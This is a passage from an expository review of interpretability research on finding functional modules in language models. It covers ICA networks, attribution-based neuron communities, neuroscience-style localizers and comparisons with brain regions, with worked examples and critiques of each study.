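The team first checked whether the same networks recur. For news, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code, they ran ICA on 100 texts together to get ten template networks. They then analysed further texts one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template, meaning that the shared units made up more than a fifth of all the units in either network. This is a lenient standard, since two networks of 30 units pass with only 11 in common. Across the four kinds of text, the matches total 2,716 in GPT-2, 648 in a 3-billion-parameter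 Qwen2.5 model, and 19 in the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM3.

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text are too few to capture them. The counts are equally consistent with ICA failing to find stable networks in larger models. Running ICA with more networks on longer texts would help decide between these explanations.

Ablation showed that some of the networks strongly affect accuracy. Switching off one network of 36 units reduced the accuracy of a GPT-2 fine-tuned to sort news stories by topic from 86.1% to 57.5%, and switching off another with only 15 units reduced it to 67.5%. Six of the ten networks had little effect. Removing all ten together, less than 2% of the units, reduced accuracy to 55.6%, while removing a random 15% of the units reduced it only to 84.9%. The number of units therefore cannot explain the difference.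 But ICA may have picked out units with unusually large activations, which would be rare in a random set. A fairer control would match both the number of units and their activity.

In the larger models, the damage was too general to reveal a function. Without the ten networks, the Qwen model scored zero on five of seven tasks. Guessing would have got some answers right on several of them, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. When ChatGLM3 had to summarise a news article with one network removed at a time, removing one of them made it repeat "12,000,000" over and over, while removing a larger one left a mostly readable summary. These networks are necessary for almost everything, and the paper does not assign a role to individual networks.

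The team also tried the reverse, keeping the networks and switching off everything else. On the news task, GPT-2 reached 68.5% accuracy with 86 units from ten networks, and 84.6%, close to the full model, with 830 units from 128 networks. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance. But they tested many networks together, so the result gives no evidence that any one network is sufficient for a task. They also didn't compare the networks with a random set of units of the same size.

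Follow-up work tested whether these networks help shrink a model. In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025), Liu, Ning and colleagues applied a variant of ICA to the outputs of the gate and up matrices, which are much closer to individual neurons. They kept the neurons that belonged to at least one network and removed others. They compared this with FLAP, which ranks neurons individually by how much their activations fluctuate. FLAP can also correct for the removed neurons, and the team borrowed this correction for some of the comparisons.

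With the correction, a Llama 2 model with 20% removed had a perplexity of 16.7 using the ICA method and 17.1 using FLAP (lower is better). With 30% removed, the order reversed, with 25.5 for ICA and 23.9 for FLAP. If groups mattered much for choosing which neurons to keep, we would expect the ICA method to have a clearer advantage over FLAP, which ignores them. However, Liu and colleagues analysed each layer separately to save computation, so their method could not find networks that span several layers.

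Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, later used the networks to detect whether one model derives from another. They extracted 64 networks from each of two models, ran both models on the same texts and measured how closely the networks' activity rose and fell together. For Llama 2 and its chat version, the best pair of networks had a correlation of 0.95. This suggests that some patterns survive fine-tuning, which would help anyone using a map to guide further training. But 0.95 is the highest correlation among 4,096 pairs, so it shows that at least one network kept its pattern of activity and provides little evidence about the rest of the map.

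ICA is still uncommon in this field. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes it as a lightweight alternative to sparse autoencoders that has received much less attention as a practical tool for language models.

### Communities of neurons that influence the same predictions

Shilov and colleagues group neurons by their estimated influence on the model's predictions instead of their activity. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly excerpts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and looked at the model's prediction for the next token. For each MLP neuron, they calculated

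$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and $p(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. This is the attribution formula from before, with zero as the altered activation and without the sign, so neurons that push against the prediction count as well.

The team kept the five neurons with the highest values in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together. Raw counts would mostly identify neurons that are important on many prompts, so the team converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what chance would predict. For example, if one neuron appears on 10,000 of the ten million prompts and another on 20,000, chance would bring them together on about 20. The standard deviation is about 4.5, so if they appear together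 60 times, the z-score is (60 − 20) / 4.5 ≈ 8.9. If two neurons appear on one million and two million prompts, chance predicts 200,000 joint appearances, and an excess of 40 would be well within random variation.

Pairs with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five joint appearances become links in a graph, and the z-score is the strength of the link. The next step is community detection, which searches a graph for groups of points with strong links among themselves. Shilov and colleagues use the Leiden algorithm, a successor to the Louvain algorithm with which Bhandari and colleagues grouped weight matrices. It moves neurons between groups to maximise a total, here one from a rule called the Constant Potts Model:

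$$\sum_c \left( w_c - \gamma\, \frac{n_c (n_c - 1)}{2} \right)$$

For each community $c$, $w_c$ is the total strength of the links inside it and $n_c$ is its number of neurons. The objective subtracts $\gamma$, the resolution parameter, for each pair of neurons in the same community, so merging two groups increases the objective only if the average link between them is stronger than $\gamma$.

If two groups of three neurons have links of strength 300 within each group and 40 between every pair of neurons across the groups, the algorithm merges them into one community of six at $\gamma$ = 32, because 40 is more than 32. At $\gamma$ = 64, it keeps the two groups separate. At $\gamma$ = 512, even the links within each group are too weak, so each neuron ends up alone. The team ran the algorithm at six values of $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128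 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

They then tested the communities on new prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the intact model and $q(t)$ is its probability after the ablation. If the intact model gives the next token a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.2 means that the ablation lowered this probability to 0.82, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it fell to about 0.5.

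A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

- Necessity: removing the community's neurons changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: removing all MLP neurons in these layers, except the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: keeping only the community and the always-on neurons in these layers changes it by at most 0.2.

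The test of layer necessity checks whether the model needs the MLPs in those layers for a prompt. If it did not need them, any group of neurons would seem sufficient. All three tests leave the attention heads and the other layers intact, so "sufficient" here means sufficient in combination with those components.

These tests also make attribution errors less serious. If the linear estimate wrongly ranks a neuron as important, the resulting community will probably fail them. An important neuron that the estimate misses is harder to catch, because it never gets into the graph.

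One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. It consists of six neurons in six layers, between layers 2 and 14. The team tested it on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, removing the community changed the model's top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". When the team kept only the six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

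Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in the six layers, which gave a median of 3.15. Some of the other neurons in those layers may favour words that do not fit "an", and without the six neurons nothing there would counteract them.

The community is also quite specific to its function. Of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed all three tests, 99.7% ended in "an". But the team tested each community only on prompts where attribution ranked at least one of its neurons among the most important. They did not measure whether removing a community has small effects on other text.

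The six neurons can largely replace one another. With only the community and the always-on neurons left in the six layers, removing any one member left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the two most useful members raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore have missed all six. Other communities are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

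### How much of the model the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues found a community that explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts. The figure fell to 8.7% when they required the same community to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve layers. By this standard, the communities account for none of the computation on about 90% of prompts, and usually for only part of it on the rest.

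Some groups would pass by chance. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the team shuffled neurons between communities while keeping the number of neurons from each layer the same. The real communities explained 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. Most of the coverage therefore depends on which neurons are grouped together, but the shuffled communities still reached nearly 30% of it.

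The same experiment is the most direct evidence so far on how to measure relatedness. When the team selected neurons by activation alone, the resulting communities explained between 2.5% and 2.7% of prompts, slightly worse than the shuffled groups. Using the gradient alone gave 6.3%, and combining the two gave the full 9.9%. This shows that neurons which are highly active at the same moment need not form a group that controls the prediction. It does not refute methods that average activity over whole texts, as Yu and colleagues do, because those methods look for much broader groups.

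The team also used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to classify 5,281 communities by comparing predictions with and without them. The classes roughly show what small groups of neurons do, although Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

| Type of function | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
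| Token suppression | making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | closing parentheses | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | vocabulary about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | finishing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | multiplication | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | no clear pattern | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most communities do something much narrower than a skill. The few grammar communities are widely useful, while each of the many phrase communities applies to fewer prompts. Some of the numerical communities come closest to what people would call a skill. One of these, made up of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, helps with explicit multiplication, finding prime factors and converting kilometres to miles.

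The method favours narrow functions in two ways. It finds frequent patterns more easily, because they provide more joint appearances to count. It also analyses only the last token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the two numbers as they appear and others may add them at the equals sign, but the graph would contain only the second set. A skill that depends on several stages of reading and reasoning would therefore be captured only in part, or missed entirely.

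### Broad topics or narrow functions

Yu and colleagues find much larger groups of neurons than Shilov and colleagues do. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the balance score implies that a typical module from Yu and colleagues has roughly 50,000 neurons, while many of the communities from Shilov and colleagues have fewer than ten. The groups' functions also differ in breadth, from "Writing" in Yu and colleagues' results to a preference for vowels after "an" in Shilov and colleagues'.

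Both could be right about their own model. Averaging over a whole text hides anything that happens at a single token and leaves mostly topic and style. Attribution for one prediction picks up token-level effects but can miss broad influences such as topic, which may affect a token through thousands of neurons whose individual effects are too small to put any of them in the top five. One could run both methods on the same model and check whether the communities for code syntax lie mostly inside the programming module. If they did, the narrow functions could be parts of the broad ones. If they were spread evenly over all the modules, the broad map would be a poor guide to the computation.

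None of the methods can determine the right scale by itself. In the approach of Yu and colleagues, a person has to choose the number of modules, and the score is not a reliable guide. In the largest model, the score fell from 64.6 million with five modules to 9.0 million with twenty, even though the average activation within modules more than doubled. The score fell because $B$ shrinks as the same neurons and texts are divided into smaller blocks. Classification accuracy improved up to 15 modules and then levelled off, but more modules also give the classifier more inputs.

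ICA also requires choosing the number of networks in advance. Liu and colleagues tried between 10 and 512 per layer and compared the perplexity of the pruned models. They got the best results with 128 and 256, and somewhat worse results with 512, perhaps because the algorithm often fails to converge with that many. This is a practical criterion, but the best number for compressing a model isn't necessarily the number of functions in it.

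Community detection requires choosing a resolution $\gamma$ instead of the number of modules, and $\gamma$ is no easier to choose. The best single value, 256, explained 5.7% of prompts, and the six values together explained 10.3%. Adding eight more values raised this by less than 0.1 percentage points. So there seems to be no single correct resolution, and some functions appear as a group only at one scale. Pooling the results captures more of these functions, but the pooled communities include many near-duplicates and no longer assign each neuron to a single module.

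A related choice is whether modules may overlap. Yu and colleagues put every neuron in exactly one module, meant to represent its main role, and propose using activations afterwards to find its other roles. Suppose we add a fifth neuron to the example with four neurons and four texts, and it has an activation of 1 on texts 1 and 3. The split scores 4.32 whichever module the neuron joins, but the algorithm must still place it in one, so the finished map would show only half of what the neuron does.

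Community detection also assigns each neuron to only one group at each resolution, so it can separate neurons that work together or leave a shared neuron out of other groups that use it. Pooling results across values of $\gamma$ allows overlap only when a neuron happens to fall into different groups at different values. ICA allows overlap within a single decomposition because a unit can have a large weight in several networks.

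*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds overlap into the definition of a group. It uses semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates the table of MLP activations as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted combination of a small number of neurons, and $Y$ gives the amount of each feature in each input. The amounts cannot be negative, so an input can contain a feature or lack it, but cannot contain its opposite. A neuron can belong to many features, with a different weight in each, which suits a model that represents features in superposition.

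Overlap between modules makes a map more realistic but harder to use for training, because unfreezing one module also unfreezes neurons that belong to others. The same problem exists with a map that has no overlap, though the map doesn't show it, because a shared neuron keeps all its roles in the model.

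## Finding the modules behind known skills, and the comparison with brain regions

A researcher can also start from a named skill and look for the units behind it. Neuroscientists have long mapped the brain this way, using short experiments called localizers. Several teams have applied this method to language models, to find modules and to learn whether they correspond to brain regions.

### Localizers in the brain

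A localizer compares two conditions that differ, as far as possible, only in the function of interest. To find the language areas, neuroscientists have a person in an MRI scanner read sentences such as "The dog chased the cat all day long" and strings of non-words such as "lut ree umly lond". Both involve recognising letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and the voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences make up that person's language network.

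AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, summarise evidence from neuroscience that the brain's language network responds strongly to language but not to music or arithmetic. People with damage only in this network have great difficulty with language, yet most can still calculate, reason and work out what others are thinking. The network therefore seems necessary for language and specific to it.

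Two other localizers have counterparts in the work on language models. The multiple demand network is active during many kinds of mentally demanding tasks, and researchers find it by contrasting hard problems with easy ones. The theory of mind network is active when people reason about what others think. Researchers find it by contrasting two kinds of stories. In one, a character wrongly believes that the keys are still in the drawer. In the other, an old photograph shows the keys in the drawer, although someone has since moved them. Both stories contain outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about what someone believes.

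In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note that some neuroscientists think this account of the brain relies too heavily on MRI, and that others question whether one can separate the form of language from its use at all.

### The language localizer in a model

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Their units were the numbers in the residual stream after each layer, which makes 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each unit, they compared the activations at the last token using Welch's $t$:

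$$t = \frac{m_S - m_N}{\sqrt{v_S/240 + v_N/240}}$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_N$ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, and $v_S$ and $v_N$ are the variances. If a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.9 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, $t$ is about 6.6. The units with the highest values form the model's "language network".

The team then set these units to zero in ten of the models. Before this, each model shown in the paper completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without the top 1% of language units, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "of An O of An O of". Removing the same number of randomly chosen units left most of the completions unchanged.

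Disabling just the top 0.125% of units, about 160 in Llama, lowered scores on three standard tests of grammar and language understanding by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Models lost much more accuracy at judging whether a sentence is acceptable than at judging whether a passage answers a question.

Hanna and colleagues argue that the ablation does not prove these units form a language network. A few units in a language model can have activations up to 20 times larger than the others in their layer, and even rounding these values can badly damage the model. If the localizer selected such outliers, setting them to zero would damage almost any ability. A random control set would probably contain few of them.

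This objection is stronger for the ablation than for the selection. Large activations alone do not raise a unit's $t$, because multiplying all its activations by 20 also multiplies their spread by 20. But an outlier unit would still be selected if its activations differed consistently between sentences and non-words. A control set with equally large activations would settle the question.

For the second line of evidence, AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded the selected units' activations on new inputs instead of ablating the units. The inputs included scrambled sentences and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. As in the brain's language network, real sentences produced the strongest response and strings of non-words produced a weak one. The units also responded less to equations and computer code than to natural language, while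 random units showed a different pattern. So the selected units respond differently to language than to other input, whether or not the damage from removing them is specific to language.

The reasoning and social localizers gave mixed results. For reasoning, the team contrasted hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, removed the top 1% of units and tested the models on mathematics questions at five difficulty levels. In three of ten models, the damage was greater on harder questions, as one would expect of a multiple demand network. For social reasoning, the team used the false-belief and false-photograph stories and tested the models on questions about where a character would look for an object. In four models, removing the selected units did more damage than removing random ones.

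These failures may come from the localizer rather than the models. It always selects the top 1% of units, even if none is specialised. The social localizer has only ten stories of each kind, so many of the 131,072 units would reach a high $t$ by chance. The models also all had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the team tested each skill on only one benchmark.

### Four domains and 46 tasks

Han and colleagues selected neurons by attribution instead of with a localizer. They tested six models from 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains, each chosen to correspond to a network in the human brain:

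- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), covering arithmetic, logic and computer code. The corresponding network is the multiple demand network.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as predicting whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels after public praise.

Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers. One pair asks for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Another describes a torch shining on charcoal, which absorbs the light, and on a steel blade, which reflects it. For each model, the team kept only tasks on which it answered both questions correctly in at least 60% of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25%. They then selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons that most supported the right answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task.

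To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This is the Jaccard overlap. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of neurons. If each task has $n$ neurons and the Jaccard overlap is $J$, the number of shared neurons is

$$s = \frac{2nJ}{1+J}$$

In a model with a million neurons, each task would have 1,000. Two tasks from the same domain would share about 229 neurons, two tasks from different domains about 58, and two random sets of that size about one.

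The domains are therefore distinct, but they do not form four separate blocks of neurons. Even within a domain, two tasks share less than a quarter of their top neurons. Across domains, the overlap is small but still far above chance, so some neurons are important for very different tasks.

The team next checked whether the overlaps alone would sort the tasks into the four expected domains. They linked each task to the five tasks with which it shared the most neurons, then used an algorithm to divide the tasks into four groups. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the expected domains was 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The four domains fit the data well, but the team set the number of groups in advance, so another number might fit as well or better.

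This groups tasks but does not assign neurons to modules. To train or remove a formal reasoning module, an engineer would still have to combine 20 lists of neurons into one, for example by averaging the attributions.

Han and colleagues then tested the neurons by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on another task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones recorded on an altered version of the second task's question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the results by domain.

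| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

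Formal reasoning raises the averages because it accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and nearly two thirds of the pairs within a domain. If every domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. The language neurons were the most specific. The social neurons had the weakest effect, and the difference between social and other tasks was not statistically significant. This partly matches the mixed social results from the localizer, even though the models are much larger and the method is different.

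### What the ablation measures

The replacement values come from a question with a different answer, so they push the model towards a mistake. To find out how much this matters, Han and colleagues also tried two neutral replacements on Qwen2.5-32B. Performance fell by 8.0 points when they replaced the formal reasoning neurons' activations with their averages and by 6.2 when they set them to zero, compared with 32.9 for the misleading values. For physical reasoning, the losses were 1.8, 3.7 and 14.9 points, in the same order.

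In every domain, the losses remained larger within the domain than outside it, so there is still evidence that the neurons are specific to their domains. The evidence that they are necessary is much weaker, because a model that loses 6 points without its top neurons for formal reasoning can evidently do most of that reasoning with other neurons.

The separation also depends on selecting very few neurons. When the team selected the top 5% for each task instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so two tasks from the same domain shared about a quarter of their selected neurons, and two from different domains shared nearly a fifth. Ablating the larger sets in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it. A larger module would therefore capture more of the skill, but ablating it would also do more damage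 elsewhere.

Han and colleagues found that removing language neurons hardly affects reasoning, even when they set the neurons to zero. This seems to contradict the earlier results of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who report that a model without its language units cannot understand the input, and so cannot do any task presented in words.

The contrast used to select the units may explain much of the difference. Comparing sentences with non-words picks out anything that responds to meaningful text, including units the model needs to read a question. Comparing "the key" with "the keys" cancels out the processing the two phrases share and leaves the neurons that help choose between "is" and "are". So Han and colleagues' language neurons are better described as neurons for grammatical and lexical choices than as everything the model uses to process language. The first team also removed a larger share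 of units, and took them from the residual stream, which every later layer reads.

### Checking for similar wording

Neuron overlap recovered the task domains much better than prompt similarity did. Han and colleagues compared the two because tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the overlap might reflect the prompts' topics. Social tasks, for example, mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. They grouped the tasks again using four measures of prompt similarity, with no information about the neurons. The best measure, which used a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, recovered the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Averages of individual word meanings reached 0.36, and counts of shared words reached 0.12.

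They also estimated how much sharing a domain adds to the overlap between two tasks after controlling for their similarity. The effect remained significant for all four similarity measures, but its coefficient was only 0.14 with the sentence-level measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three. Similar meaning therefore seems to account for a good part of the pattern, but not all of it. Shared domain and similar meaning are hard to separate completely because tasks that require the same kind of reasoning are usually about similar things.

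Some of the overlap within the physical and language domains may come from tasks that nearly repeat each other. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "those". A stricter test would present every kind of reasoning in the same set of formats.

As another check, the team ran all the tasks on GPT-2, which is 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the main models. GPT-2 answered both questions correctly in 77% of the pairs in the language tasks, but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the reasoning domains, mostly because it gave the same answer to both questions. Overlap was 2.7 times higher within domains than across them, but only 1.6 times higher without the language tasks. In the main models, the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 5.9.

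If the prompts alone produced the modules, GPT-2 should show them too, so their absence supports Han and colleagues' interpretation. It is weaker evidence for their further claim that the modules depend on the ability to solve the tasks. Attribution explains why a model answers two questions differently, so it reveals little when the model answers both the same way. GPT-2 might have specialised neurons that this method can't detect. Comparing checkpoints of one large model before and after it learns to reason would be more informative.

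### Formal and functional language

In 2024, Kyle Mahowald and co-workers proposed a broader division between formal and functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings. Functional competence means using language to do something, such as reasoning, recalling facts or keeping track of a story. In people, the brain's language network handles formal competence, and other networks handle much of functional competence.

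Hanna and colleagues tested for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced the activity outside it with activity from an altered input. The circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, and ranged from 0.71% of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for remembering the colours of objects.

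The circuits for formal tasks overlap more with one another than with the circuits for functional tasks, but the difference is much too small to define a language module. If formal competence were one module, the formal circuits would have much in common with one another and little in common with the functional ones. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.15 means that two tasks share about 26% of their connections, and 0.11 means that they share about 20%.

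The measure has a drawback when circuits differ in size. Even if the agreement circuit lay entirely inside the colour circuit, their overlap could not exceed 0.71 / 3.00, or about 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the full model's score on the task, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the score when all the activity comes from the altered input. For example, if the full model scores 0.8, the altered activity scores −0.6 and another task's circuit scores 0.1, then $F$ = 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5, so that circuit recovers half of the performance.

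The division did appear by this measure. Circuits for formal tasks performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks performed better on other functional tasks. This may be because related tasks share a few connections that account for much of the performance but differ in many minor ones. Jaccard overlap would miss this because it counts every connection equally.

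Treating each MLP layer as a single component may also hide modules. If arithmetic and grammar used separate neurons in the same layer, the circuits for both tasks would include that layer. Han and colleagues found that their domains do use mostly different neurons in the same middle and late layers. They also object that "functional" groups several kinds of reasoning that the brain handles separately, so there is no reason to expect high overlap within that category.

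That objection does not explain the low overlap among the formal tasks. Two studies from 2026 suggest that formal language contains several smaller modules. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) found common units for different kinds of agreement. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found a shared mechanism in the early to middle layers for sentences like "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of a verb that comes later. It found no shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative word or a question before them.

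These results may also explain why Han and colleagues found a clearer language domain. Most of their language tasks involve agreement or the choice between singular and plural, where the evidence for shared units is strongest. With more tasks about word meaning or sentence structure, they might have found a looser group.

### Matching units to brain recordings

The studies so far compare the organisation of models and brains indirectly, by looking at which tasks go together in each. Researchers can also compare activity by running a model on the text that a person reads or hears in the scanner, then fitting a linear formula that predicts each voxel's response from the model's activations. They test the formula on text not used for fitting, and the correlation between predicted and actual responses measures how well the model matches the brain.

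AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but mainly when they used very few units. The advantage disappeared with larger sets. Random units from the residual stream evidently carry much of the same information, so good predictions do not show that the model keeps this information in a separate module.

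Guo (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, made a finer comparison by using sparse autoencoders to decompose GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into 16,000 to 32,000 features per layer. Features related to meaning, used alone, predicted brain activity 94% as well as the best prediction. Guo also divided them into five categories and used earlier neuroscience to predict where in the brain each should match best. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72. This is more specific evidence than an overall score because the prediction for each category could have failed separately. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity was modest, at 0.285, though noise in brain recordings limits how high any model can score.

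*Back to the Feature* suggests why earlier studies could miss such differences. It compared a model's activations with electrical recordings from people listening to a story. With the raw activations, all brain regions seemed to match the same parts of the model because of polysemantic units. When the study separated the activations into sparse features, a temporal region and a frontal region matched different sets of features.

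Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a brain-inspired map of this kind in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They clustered sparse features by how strongly each responds to different evaluation datasets, and called the clusters "parcels", the term neuroscientists use for divisions of the brain's surface. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270 using a score that combined cluster quality, description quality and lack of duplication. The texts that most activated the same parcel had an average similarity of 0.638, compared with 0.433 for texts from different parcels.

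Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. Matched parcels in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models also behaved more alike than random ones. Parcels predicted human brain activity better than conventional model representations did, especially in association cortex, which combines information from several senses and supports abstract thought.

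This supports using parcels to summarize a model's activity, but it is weaker evidence that the model has the same divisions as the brain. The clustering uses responses to whole datasets, so parcels may partly reflect topics, as in Yu and colleagues' modules. The researchers also arrange the capabilities in four levels, from perception to application, using a scheme adapted from educational psychology. Sun and colleagues state that their comparison does not imply biological equivalence.

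*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares models that each specialise in one kind of cognition. As its title indicates, each expert aligns better with the brain systems that handle its specialty. This is evidence about specialised models, but an ordinary model may not contain the same divisions.

Some comparisons with the brain concern only the overall shape of the network. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* linked features that are active together in two small Gemma 3 models, and found that the resulting networks share four properties with cortical networks, including tight communities and a few highly connected hubs. Such properties are common in complex networks (airline routes also have hubs and communities), so the resemblance does not show that models and brains divide up the same functions. Bhandari and colleagues found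 almost no agreement between their weight-matrix communities and human categories of skill, and instead compared the pattern with the more distributed organisation of bird and small-mammal brains.

### How far the analogy goes

Han and colleagues give the strongest argument for taking the comparison seriously. When unrelated species evolve the same trait, such as echolocation in bats and whales, biologists take this as evidence that the trait solves a problem both species face. Language models and brains develop in very different ways, so if both end up with separate neurons for language and for several kinds of reasoning, the separation may help any system that has to do all these things.

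Han and colleagues also conclude that specialisation does not require an energy shortage. Saving energy could explain why brains have modules, which is a long-standing question. Neural activity uses a great deal of energy, and a brain can use less by activating only a small set of specialised cells for each task. Training a language model involves no penalty for using more neurons, but Han and colleagues still found specialisation.

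They propose interference as the alternative explanation. Reading a detective novel may require understanding the sentences, working out a bullet's path and guessing a suspect's motives at the same time. If the same neurons handled all three, the signals could get mixed up. Learning could also cause interference, because an update that improves physical reasoning might disturb social reasoning. Using separate neurons for each skill would reduce both problems.

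However, language models and brains are less independent than bats and whales. Language models learn from text written by people, who separate these subjects. Mathematics often appears in textbooks and gossip in novels, with different vocabulary and conventions. A model could develop specialised neurons because its training data separate the subjects, even if specialisation offered no general advantage. Training models on data that mix the domains in different proportions would help distinguish these explanations.

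Han and colleagues' matching of tasks to brain networks is also partly a hypothesis. They say that many of their 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. For example, they assigned a social task to the theory of mind network because of what neuroscientists know about the network in general. Scanning people during these tasks would show whether tasks that share neurons in a model also share brain regions.

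The comparison is harder because a voxel contains many thousands of brain cells, whereas Han and colleagues compare single neurons. Two grammar tasks could activate the same voxels while using different cells within them. In a model, two language tasks share only about 180 of every 1,000 top neurons, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for the brain's language network.

Position is a more basic difference. A brain region occupies one place, where neighbouring cells share short connections and a blood supply, so a stroke can damage them together. Neurons within a layer of a language model have no meaningful position, because the layer's output is a sum over them. An engineer could shuffle the neurons, moving each one's weights with it, without changing that output. A module in a model is therefore a list of units and has no border. The layer a neuron is in still matters, but the reasoning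 domains occupy much the same layers, so depth doesn't separate them either.

The brain analogy is weakest as a guide to fine-tuning, because a model organised like the brain need not change through learning in the same way. Han and colleagues' explanation suggests that separate neurons let a model learn in one domain without forgetting another. But they did not train any of the models, so did not test whether changing the neurons for physical reasoning would improve it or leave social reasoning intact.

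Even in people, a map of where a typical adult brain carries out each function does not show where else the brain could learn it. Han and colleagues mention patients who had one hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy. These patients can develop close-to-normal abilities with the remaining hemisphere, even though language normally depends mainly on the left one.

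## Testing whether a module does what its label says

If a module is correctly labeled "arithmetic", removing it should hurt arithmetic more than other skills, including on questions that weren't used to find the module. Held-out inputs and random controls come first, because failing some checks makes the later ones pointless. Tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity come next. After that, researchers can check whether another search finds the same module and whether another team gives it the same label.

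### Held-out inputs and random controls

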